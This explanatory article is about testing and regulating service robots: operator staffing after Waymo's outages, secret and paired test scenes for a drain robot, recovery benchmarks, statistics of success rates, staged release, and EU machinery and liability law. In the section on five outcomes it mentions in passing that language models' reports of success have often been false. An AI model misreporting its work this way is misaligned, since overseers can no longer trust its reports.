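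Accounts of the cause differ. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. CBS News reports that the mobile network also failed and the cars lost contact with their base, which Waymo's account doesn't mention. The engineering professor Billy Riggs told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, but that regulations required them to have one.

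More staff would have shortened the backlog, but they couldn't have reached a car without a signal. A fallback that works offline, such as parking at the kerb before asking for help, would have been useful in both cases. Smith also pointed out that some of the taxis were blocking each other. To clear them, staff may need to respond to particular cars first instead of treating each request separately.

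Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to park and brought them back to depots in groups. It then began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces questions about power cuts, but not about other events that affect many cars. In November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service again after several taxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

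Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In February 2026, Senator Markey's office sent seven companies questions about their remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey later asked the regulator to investigate the industry.

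### How many operators a fleet needs

The minimum number of operators is easy to calculate:

operators busy = robots × requests per hour × minutes per request / 60

If 200 robots each ask for help twice an hour and each request takes an operator 3 minutes, they need 200 × 2 × 3 / 60 = 20 operators. If they each ask six times an hour, they need 60.

Twenty operators would be busy every minute, without breaks, and any random cluster of requests would leave a queue that they never had time to clear. The standard queueing formula for call centres, which assumes that requests arrive independently, shows how much a few extra people help:

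| Operators | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 20 | Grows without limit |
| 21 | About 2.3 minutes |
| 22 | About 50 seconds |
| 24 | About 13 seconds |

So 24 operators would be plenty on a normal day. Suppose something then makes every robot need help after 7 minutes of work. If help came immediately, each robot would make six requests an hour. But the 24 operators can answer only 8 requests a minute, so each of the 200 robots gets help only once every 25 minutes. It spends 7 of those minutes working, 3 with an operator and 15 waiting. At any moment, about 120 robots are standing still, waiting for an operator.

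Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. If all the cars were on the road, the agents could give each one an average of 1.4 minutes of help an hour. That is enough if cars rarely need help, but requests quickly use up the agents' time when traffic lights go out across a city.

Keeping 60 operators on duty for a rare emergency would be expensive, and one operator can often give the same answer to many robots. Suppose heavy rain fills the main sewer, and 100 drain robots report standing water within ten minutes. At 3 minutes each, one operator would need five hours to answer them separately. If the software detects that the reports come from the same district and started together, the operator can look at two or three pictures and tell all the robots to keep their water off and wait. Robots with an open grate should be answered first,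 because the others can wait with little harm.

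## Testing for situations nobody listed

The drain robot now has a water check, a planner, a force limit and a fallback. These still need testing in situations its makers did not anticipate. Any test the makers write is a list of the situations they thought of, so it has the same kind of gaps as the script. They can do better by having other people write the test and not looking at it until the robot is finished.

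### Keeping the test secret

Developers quickly improve their scores on a test they can see. RoboDojo, the benchmark where extra steps helped Astra, has 42 public simulated tasks. On 4 August 2026, the best controller on its leaderboard averaged a 14.9% success rate, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). By November, *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reported 84.4% for a new system. Much of that gain is probably real progress, but the score doesn't show how well the system would do on a task outside the public set.

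A secret test of the drain robot could run like this:

1. The developers hand over a fixed version of the software.
2. Plumbers and caretakers who had no part in building it choose the buildings, the grates and the blockages.
3. Other outsiders devise disturbances, such as moving the bucket halfway through the job or splashing foam on the camera.
4. The testers write down the scoring rules before the first run.
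5. Afterwards the developers get the scenes. They can use them to check later versions, but the next secret test needs new ones.

Figure did some of this for Helix 2.5. Infobae reports that the company set its scoring rules beforehand and didn't use any test results to choose which version of the model to test. But Figure ran the test itself, and nobody deliberately tried to cause problems for the robot.

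Plumbers also forget some situations, but a formula from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good estimates how much a collection of incidents leaves out. The probability that the next incident is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If plumbers' records cover 200 blocked drains, and 12 kinds of blockage appear only once, about 6% of future blockages will be of a kind that isn't in the records. The estimate assumes that future drains resemble the recorded ones.

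### Two drains that look the same

A robot can pass a test that uses a single scene by luck. For example, a robot that always lifts the grate will deal with every cloth. Testers can catch this by using pairs of scenes that differ in one fact, as in the lamp test that Tsai and colleagues proposed.

| What differs | First scene | Second scene |
|---|---|---|
| The blockage | Grease: keep washing | Cloth: stop the jet and lift the grate |
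| The object under the grate | Cloth: pull it out | Cable: leave it and call a person |
| The grate | Loose: lift it | Screwed down: call a person |
| What happened earlier | The robot rinsed its gripper: hand over a tool | Something interrupted the rinsing: rinse again first |

The robot passes a pair only if it gets both scenes right. A robot that always lifts the grate gets half the scenes in the first row right but passes none of the pairs. A robot that chooses at random passes about a quarter of the pairs.

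In the last row, the two scenes can look identical to the camera, so the robot needs a record of its earlier actions to tell them apart. Most tests don't check whether it keeps one, because they start every task from a clean state. Tsai and colleagues want testers to start some tasks in whatever state the previous task left behind.

They also recommend harmless substitutes for dangerous objects. A disconnected cable with a force sensor works as well as a live one, because a robot that pulls either one has failed the test. The sensor measures the force of the pull, which is not direct evidence of how badly anyone would have been hurt.

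### Five outcomes instead of one success rate

For each run, the testers record one of five outcomes:

- **Completed:** the drain is clear and nothing went wrong on the way.
- **Recovered:** something went wrong, but the robot put it right and finished.
- **Stopped safely:** the robot gave up, left the drain in a safe state and called somebody.
- **Needed a person:** a tester had to step in without being called. Tsai and colleagues would report this as a rescue, and not credit the robot with preventing the harm.
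- **Caused harm:** the floor flooded, something broke or somebody got hurt. This outcome overrides the others, even if the drain is clear.

The testers should measure the result themselves, because language models' reports of success have often been false. In this case, that includes putting a camera down the pipe to check whether the jet has pushed the cloth further in.

Here are invented results for two robots, each tested on 100 drains:

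| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 45 | 58 |
| Recovered | 15 | 2 |
| Stopped safely | 36 | 6 |
| Needed a person | 4 | 16 |
| Caused harm | 0 | 18 |
| **Success rate** | **60%** | **60%** |

At the earlier prices of $20 for a cleaner's visit and $2,000 for a flood, Robot A's 40 visits cost $800. Robot B needs only 22 visits, but if each harmful run causes a flood, its total cost is $36,440.

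Robot A's 36 safe stops weren't all necessarily good decisions. If many of them happened at greasy drains that the jet would have cleared, the robot gives up too easily. The paired scenes show whether it does, because giving up is right in only one scene of each pair.

Partial-credit scores can hide as much as success rates do. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated homes, a run's score is the share of the task's goal conditions that the robot met. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports average scores of 0.500 for hanging pictures and 0.508 for sorting vegetables. But the robot finished hanging the pictures in five of ten runs and met none of the goal conditions in the other five, while it never finished sorting the vegetables.

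### Starting from a robot's own failures

Testers can also collect trouble that nobody had to imagine, by recording how robots actually fail. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Recover*, did this in simulation:

1. Six trained controllers attempted 130 ordinary LIBERO tasks. Nobody disturbed the scene.
2. A vision-language model watched the videos and marked the moment when each failed run went wrong.
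3. A program copied the positions of the robot and the objects from the simulator, to serve as the starting point of a new test.
4. The vision-language model sorted the failures by what it would take to put them right, and people checked its work.

This produced 2,178 starting points. In the test, the program shifts the objects by up to 2 centimetres and starts the gripper either open or closed. The controller then has 26 seconds of simulated time to finish the original task.

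OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary runs. From the failure states it averaged 23.0% over the four groups of tasks (the paper's text gives 20.8%, which doesn't match its own table). GR00T N1.5 fell from 86.5% to 17.8%. The kind of failure made a large difference:

| What the robot has to do | OpenVLA-OFT's success, by group of tasks |
|---|---|
| Try the same action again | 39–57% |
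| Change the action, such as gripping a carton that has fallen over | 12–42% |
| Put the object back in a usable position first | 9–25% |
| Move something else out of the way first | 0–9% |

The cloth belongs in the last row. In one of these scenes, a bowl stood between the gripper and a wine bottle. The controller kept reaching for the bottle and hitting the bowl, even though it had trained on recordings of recoveries. In the largest group of tasks, none of the six controllers succeeded at this level.

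The fall from 97% to 23% looks worse than it is, because the researchers collected states in which controllers had got stuck and apparently did not include slips that a controller corrected by itself. The results table also gives OpenVLA-OFT and π0 identical non-zero figures in six of 16 places. This may be a copying error, so I would not rely on small differences between models.

Four people then steered the simulated arm out of 413 of these situations, producing 3,184 recordings. The researchers mixed them with the ordinary training data, where they made up 40% of the frames. Recovery improved only slightly, and ordinary success hardly changed:

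| Controller | Recovery before | Recovery after | Ordinary before | Ordinary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0% | 25.4% | 97.1% | 96.6% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% | 21.2% | 86.5% | 87.2% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the controllers learned how to act from a failed state, but not how to notice that they had entered one. In ordinary runs, for example, a controller that missed a bowl still carried its empty gripper to the plate. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit in ordinary runs. GR00T failed 13.5% of them, so rescuing an extra 3.4% of those failures would raise its success rate by only about half a percentage point. For OpenVLA-OFT, the gain would be less than a tenth of a point.

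Checking the camera more often had a clearer benefit. Recovery got worse as the researchers raised the number of movements between checks from 4 (a fifth of a second) to 32 (1.6 seconds).

This method would turn every job the drain robot failed into a test. But Liu and colleagues kept only situations from which the robot could still finish the task, so a robot that rightly gives up scores zero.

### Evaluations by outsiders

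*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) tests controllers on real robot arms. Evaluators at seven universities set up any scene and task they like. A server sends each evaluator two controllers without identifying them. The evaluator runs both from the same starting position, scores their progress from 0 to 100 and says which was better.

The first round compared seven controllers in 612 such pairings. The evaluators then ran the other five controllers on each task, for a total of 4,284 runs, to get a reference ranking. The pairings matched that ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, but they had an advantage because the reference ranking came from the same scenes.

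Outsiders can distort a test too. Pertsch announced in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (June 2026) that the maintainers had found some evidence of manipulation and changed their procedures. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that some teams that volunteered as evaluators often left assigned comparisons unfinished. The leaderboard now marks controllers with few results. One of those, from the Chinese company Spirit, was competing for first place at the time. The review found no clear winner across the leaderboards it compared.

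The BEHAVIOR Challenge has newer results, from November 2026, though only in simulation. Stanford's published rules base the final ranking on hidden versions of the challenge's 100 household tasks. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that the second-placed system scored 0.615 and fully completed 41.2% of its runs. Since a completed run scores 1, its unfinished runs must have averaged about 0.35. The 2025 winner had scored 0.260 on 50 tasks.

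Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, came ninth. They gave GPT-6 Astra 14 tasks, on which it averaged 0.639, while their trained controller averaged 0.108. They picked those tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, and Astra had also practised beforehand, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two would compare on the other 86.

Every team in this contest knew the tasks and had 200 demonstrations of each, and only the versions of those tasks were secret. RoboArena's evaluators have more freedom to choose tasks, but they don't deliberately introduce problems. Neither evaluation would show how a robot handles an unexpected problem such as a cloth under a grate.

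### How much a success rate proves

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports that robot researchers usually compare controllers over 20 to 30 real runs each. That is few enough for chance to produce large differences. If two controllers both have a 50% chance of success on each run and each gets 20 runs, one will beat the other by at least 20 percentage points in about 27% of comparisons.

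Stopping a test as soon as the results look good makes false conclusions even more likely. Testers should fix the number of runs in advance or use a method that allows for early stopping. Badithela and colleagues developed such a method for ranking several controllers, and it needed up to 50% fewer real runs than other rigorous methods.

Helix 2.5's 237 successes in 420 attempts make a rate *p* of 56.4%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% range would be

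*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 56.4% ± 4.7%

or about 52% to 61%. But there were about 14 attempts in each home, and a home with a thick carpet or a dark bedroom can spoil several of them. Statisticians allow for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per home and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1.

| *ρ* | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% range |
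|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52–61% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 49–64% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 46–67% |

Figure's published totals aren't enough to calculate *ρ*. A tester with time for 420 attempts would learn more about performance in new homes by making one attempt in each of 420 homes, though driving to them all would cost far more.

### How many harmless jobs are enough

Suppose each job has a probability *p* of causing harm. The chance of no harm in *n* independent jobs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*pn*), which drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* jobs without harm, we can say with 95% confidence only that *p* is below about 3/*n*.

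Showing that a drain robot causes harm in fewer than one in 1,000 jobs takes about 3,000 jobs without harm. At ten jobs a day, that is 300 days for one robot or three days for 100 of them. If one job causes harm, the total needed rises to about 4,700.

Even testing a robot on 3,000 ordinary jobs reveals little about how it handles unlisted situations. If one job in 200 involves one, the robot would meet only about 15 of them. A robot that does harm in 18% of unlisted situations could get through those 15 without doing any.

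Staging unexpected situations is more efficient. If the robot gets through 300 different secret scenes without causing harm, it will probably cause harm in fewer than 1% of unlisted situations. If one job in 200 involves such a situation, fewer than one job in 20,000 should result in harm from this cause. This estimate holds only if the staged scenes are like the real ones, which nobody can fully check.

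### What simulation can add

A simulator can run thousands of scenes overnight with no risk of flooding. It can also replay a job up to a certain moment, change one earlier event and continue, which is almost impossible with a real drain. Tsai and colleagues suggest starting from real failures, varying details such as friction or where people stand, and then building new tests from the variants that come closest to causing harm. This finds weaknesses quickly, but because the search favours scenes likely to cause failures, the share of runs that fail isn't an estimate of how often the robot will fail in real use.

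Simulators seem fairly good at ranking controllers. NVIDIA reports that rankings on its RoboLab benchmark correlate strongly with RoboArena's real-world rankings. *MESA* (2026) also found broad agreement for controllers trained on data from its own simulator. Versions trained on real data succeeded too rarely in the simulator to be ranked, so a simulated success rate can be far from the real one.

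For the same reason, 3,000 simulated jobs completed without harm don't count towards the 3,000 above. A simulated cloth packs more tightly under the jet only if a programmer included that behaviour, and a programmer who had thought of it would already have fixed the script.

### Releasing the robot in stages

RoboArena doesn't send a new controller straight to its evaluators. A specially trained person first runs it in a few scenes, ready to intervene, much like the test driver of an autonomous car. A drain robot could start the same way and earn its independence (the law may also require a formal assessment, which the next section covers):

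| Stage | Who watches | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Test drains | A tester holding a stop button | 300 secret scenes without harm |
| One building | A caretaker in the room, who approves every lift of the grate | 300 jobs in a row without an unrequested intervention |
| Ten buildings | A remote operator who answers calls | 3,000 jobs without harm |
| More buildings of the same kind | The operator, with spot checks | None: the monitoring continues |

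With one robot in each building, the second and third stages would take about a month each.

Harm should be rare by then, so the operator learns more from near-misses. For the drain robot, a near-miss could be water that stopped 5 millimetres short of the corridor, a pull that reached the force limit, or a person who walked up to the open hole. The robot should save its readings from the minute before each one. If the same near-miss happens twice, the operator should recreate it in the test drains.

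The operator should add one new condition at a time to the robot's designed range, such as a new type of grate. The new grate needs its own secret test scenes, because 3,000 harmless jobs with the old type are little evidence that the robot can handle the new one safely. Retraining the controller also restarts much of the count of harmless jobs, since even a few training steps can change how a robot behaves.

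The conditions for withdrawing the robot should be in writing before its first job, so that nobody has to decide after an accident, as Cruise's managers did, whether the data justify a halt. Waiting for statistical proof would be slow. If the true rate of harm were an acceptable one in 1,000, at least two floods in the first 500 jobs would happen about 9% of the time, and only a third flood would make chance an unlikely explanation. It is cheaper to stop all the robots after the first flood and restart them once somebody has found the cause.

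## Safety standards, product law and liability

However well the drain robot performs in tests, its maker can sell it in the European Union (EU) only after assessing its risks in writing, meeting a set of legal safety requirements and declaring that it has done so. Machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027 fall under the Machinery Directive of 2006. From the next day, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. TÜV Nord's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* states that there is no transition period in which both apply.

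The regulation exempts household appliances that EU laws on electrical or radio equipment already cover, so it does not apply to some home robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners. It is less clear whether a humanoid that does chores counts as a household appliance.

### What the risk assessment assumes

The regulation requires a risk assessment in five steps, which for the drain robot might look like this:

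1. **Set the limits.** The robot washes floor drains in plant rooms. Reasonably foreseeable misuse might include a cleaner using the jet to wash a wall.
2. **Identify the hazards.** The jet can injure skin, and people can slip on a wet floor.
3. **Estimate each risk** from how severe the injury could be and how likely it is.
4. **Decide** which risks need reducing.
5. **Reduce them in a fixed order.** The maker first removes the hazard if it can, for example by using a weaker jet. It then adds protection, such as a valve that closes when the water rises. Warnings in the manual come last.

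The legal test for the second step is what a maker could have foreseen, so the list doesn't have to cover every possible situation, but it may have to include some that the programmers didn't think of. The requirements apply under the conditions the maker foresees and also in "foreseeable abnormal situations". Plumbers know that cloths end up in drains, so the cloth probably counts as foreseeable even though the script has no rule for it.

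A situation that nobody could have foreseen is harder to cover. Tsai and colleagues note that ISO 13482, the main safety standard for personal-care robots, likewise applies to intended or reasonably foreseeable use. They want protection to extend to unseen situations too, which neither text clearly requires.

### Which standards exist

Makers don't have to follow standards, but most do. If the EU has officially listed a standard, a product that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

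That presumption may not extend to a robot's AI. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), officials said they were reviewing around 670 older standards for listing under the new regulation. They will add restrictions where a standard doesn't cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal-care robots | Published |
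| ISO 13482, revised | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Awaiting formal approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | Rules common to service and industrial robots | Working draft in April 2026 |
| UL 3300 | Robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment | Published, mainly for North America |

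The revision of ISO 13482 matters most for the drain robot, because the 2014 edition covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things or carry people. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends the scope to professional and commercial service robots. It also includes more on functional safety, meaning how reliably the safety functions work.

Robots that balance need their own standard because cutting their power can make them fall. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots with legs or wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A humanoid in a kitchen or a restaurant is therefore outside the standard's scope, and the abstract refers makers of such robots to standards like ISO 13482.

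Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the balancing standard. They aim to publish it around May 2028, which she called fast for a standard, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. She added that humanoids sit on the boundary between industrial and service robots, so the group is defining the scope carefully to avoid overlap. Companies already sell humanoid cleaning services, well before the standard is due.

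### How hard a robot may press

ISO 10218 applies to factories, but service robot makers can borrow its approach to contact with people. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains that the new edition brings in the rules for robots that work alongside people. Those rules come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that set these limits, among others:

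| Part of the body | Sustained pressing | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 newtons | No value given |
| Abdomen | 110 newtons | 220 newtons |
| Chest | 140 newtons | 280 newtons |
| Hands and fingers | 140 newtons | 280 newtons |

The specification also gives a way to turn an impact limit into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*, so the highest permitted speed is

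*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*_body + 1/*m*_robot

Here *F* is the impact limit, and the two masses are the effective masses of the body part and the robot. For the chest, the specification uses an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms gives *μ* = 8, so it may move at up to 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 metres per second. If it picks up a 10-kilogram bucket, the speed limit falls to about 0.48 metres per second. A robot that handles unfamiliar objects therefore has to measure its load before it can calculate its speed limit.

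The limits are based on when healthy adults begin to feel pain, so they may be too high for children or frail patients. A force below its limit can also produce too much pressure. The drain robot's 10-newton pull is far below the force limit for a hand, but if a sharp edge concentrates it on one square millimetre, the pressure is 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. The specification allows roughly 190 to 300 for sustained pressure on parts of the hand. Contact limits also do not prevent other hazards, such as a flood or an open hole.

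### Harm without a fault

Much of safety engineering deals with parts that break or software that has bugs. The drain robot and the Cruise taxi did harm while working as designed. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, addresses this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. The drain robot's situations could be sorted like this:

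| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Grease that the jet clears | Somebody walks up to the running jet |
| **Unknown** | An unusual colour of floor tile | A cloth under the grate |

The aim is to make both groups of hazards, known and unknown, acceptably small. Testing and incident reports turn unknown hazards into known ones, and design changes then make those harmless. After the first flood, for example, the cloth is a known hazard, and adding a rule that shuts off the jet makes it mostly harmless.

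The check on rising water also reduces the number of unknown hazardous scenarios, because it works whatever the cause of the blockage. But giving the robot a planner that lets it lift the grate creates new unknown hazards, such as a valve float tangled in the cloth. An engineer who applied ISO 21448 to an improvising robot would therefore have to repeat the search for hazards with every new skill.

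Under the standard, developers use evidence from analysis and testing to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, though they can't determine how many unknown hazards remain. The standard applies only to road vehicles, but service robot makers can use the same method voluntarily.

### Rules for behaviour that evolves

The Machinery Regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that work with varying levels of autonomy:

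- The risk assessment must include hazards from the behaviour's intended evolution, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale.
- The machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space".
- Software that performs safety functions must allow its safety decisions to be recorded, and the maker must ensure that the data is kept for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.
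- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why.

Under another rule, which covers control systems in general, neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. This fits the earlier design in which a planner can lower the force limit but never raise it.

The rule about a defined task is harder to reconcile with improvisation. If the maker defines the task as washing drains, a robot that lifts the grate has gone beyond it. If the task is clearing drains, including removing loose objects, the robot may lift the grate, but the maker then has to assess the risks from open holes, broken glass and live cables. A task defined as "doing household chores" would be so broad that a convincing assessment seems almost impossible.

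### When an outsider has to check

Makers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do this work. Two of the categories concern machine learning. One covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and the other covers machines with built-in self-evolving systems that perform safety functions.

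For a machine with a built-in safety system that learns, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) advise assessing only that system, not the whole machine.

The drain robot uses fixed rules, which don't learn, to close the valve and limit its force. The planner's purpose is to clear the drain. The maker could therefore probably approve the robot without an outside check of how it improvises. This encourages makers to keep learning out of their safety functions, which is sensible, but it leaves the maker alone to judge the least predictable part of the robot. But if the robot relies on a trained network to recognise cables before it pulls, that network arguably performs a safety function.

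Even then, the network might not count as "self-evolving" if it stopped learning before the robot was sold. Four European associations of machinery makers complained in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (September 2025) that the term was open to interpretation and that this could affect a machine's basic architecture. They asked that the assessment rules for AI not apply until at least 24 months after official guidance was final.

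The European Trade Union Confederation objected that such machines are classed as high-risk for good reason and that outside assessment is crucial. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that the makers dropped the request about AI from their 2026 paper without explanation and kept only the one on cybersecurity.

The Commission still plans to publish a non-binding guide to the regulation in late 2026. According to IBF Solutions, the first draft chapters cover cybersecurity, restraint systems, vibrations and overhead power lines. A manufacturer may therefore have to decide what "self-evolving" means before the official explanation is published.

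### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act would have applied its requirements for high-risk AI directly to some machinery. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the act where most of those requirements don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this late amendment as having long been contentious.

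The change also narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for automation or convenience. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* adds that AI whose failure could endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. The drain robot's planner could be described either way, since it automates a job but could leave a hole open.

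Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the change leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules for two years. This gap exists for subjects such as training data quality, but it is smaller than the article suggests because the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour start in January 2027, and the AI Act's high-risk rules for products were also postponed to August 2028.

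The rules may differ for a home robot that counts as radio equipment rather than machinery, because the AI Act still applies directly to radio equipment. High-risk AI in such a robot would have to meet the act's own requirements from August 2028.

### Learning after the sale

If a caretaker teaches a hospital's drain robot to lift grates a year after the hospital bought it, the original safety assessment may not cover the hazard of an open hole in the floor.

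Under the Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a later physical or digital change that the maker didn't plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. A company that makes such a change takes on the maker's duties for the affected part, or for the whole machine if the change affects the safety of the whole.

If the maker sold the robot with a teaching function, the lesson is a planned change, so the maker should have assessed what people might teach it. If the hospital instead replaced the controller with its own, the hospital could become responsible. But a new hazard alone does not meet the definition. For example, the change would not qualify if the open hole needed only a warning sign as extra protection.

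In practice, the maker could limit what the robot can learn by assessing a set of permitted actions and force limits in advance and allowing new lessons only within them. Anything outside them, such as pulling on a cable, would need a new assessment and an update from the maker.

### Who pays for the flood

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies through each member state's laws, covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

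Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, courts must consider how a robot's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. The directive's preamble adds that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. A maker can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update under its control.

In most cases, makers can defend themselves by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have known, not what the maker's own programmers thought of, so this defence would probably fail if the unanticipated situation was as ordinary as a cloth in a drain.

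The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A family could therefore claim under it for a flooded flat, but a hospital with a flooded plant room would have to rely on its contract, its insurer or other national law.

Courts can order a maker to disclose the evidence it has, and can presume a defect if it refuses. But people generally have three years to sue, while the Machinery Regulation requires safety-decision data to be kept for only one. Someone who sues in the second year may therefore find that the maker has already deleted the record of why the robot pulled.

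### The United States

The United States does not generally require service robots to be approved before they go on sale. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about consumer products with defects that could create a substantial hazard, and employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards. The UL 3300 safety standard is voluntary at the national level, although a customer or insurer may insist on it.

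Liability depends mostly on state law. In many states, a person who claims a design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For the drain robot, a lawyer could point to the water check as a simple alternative.
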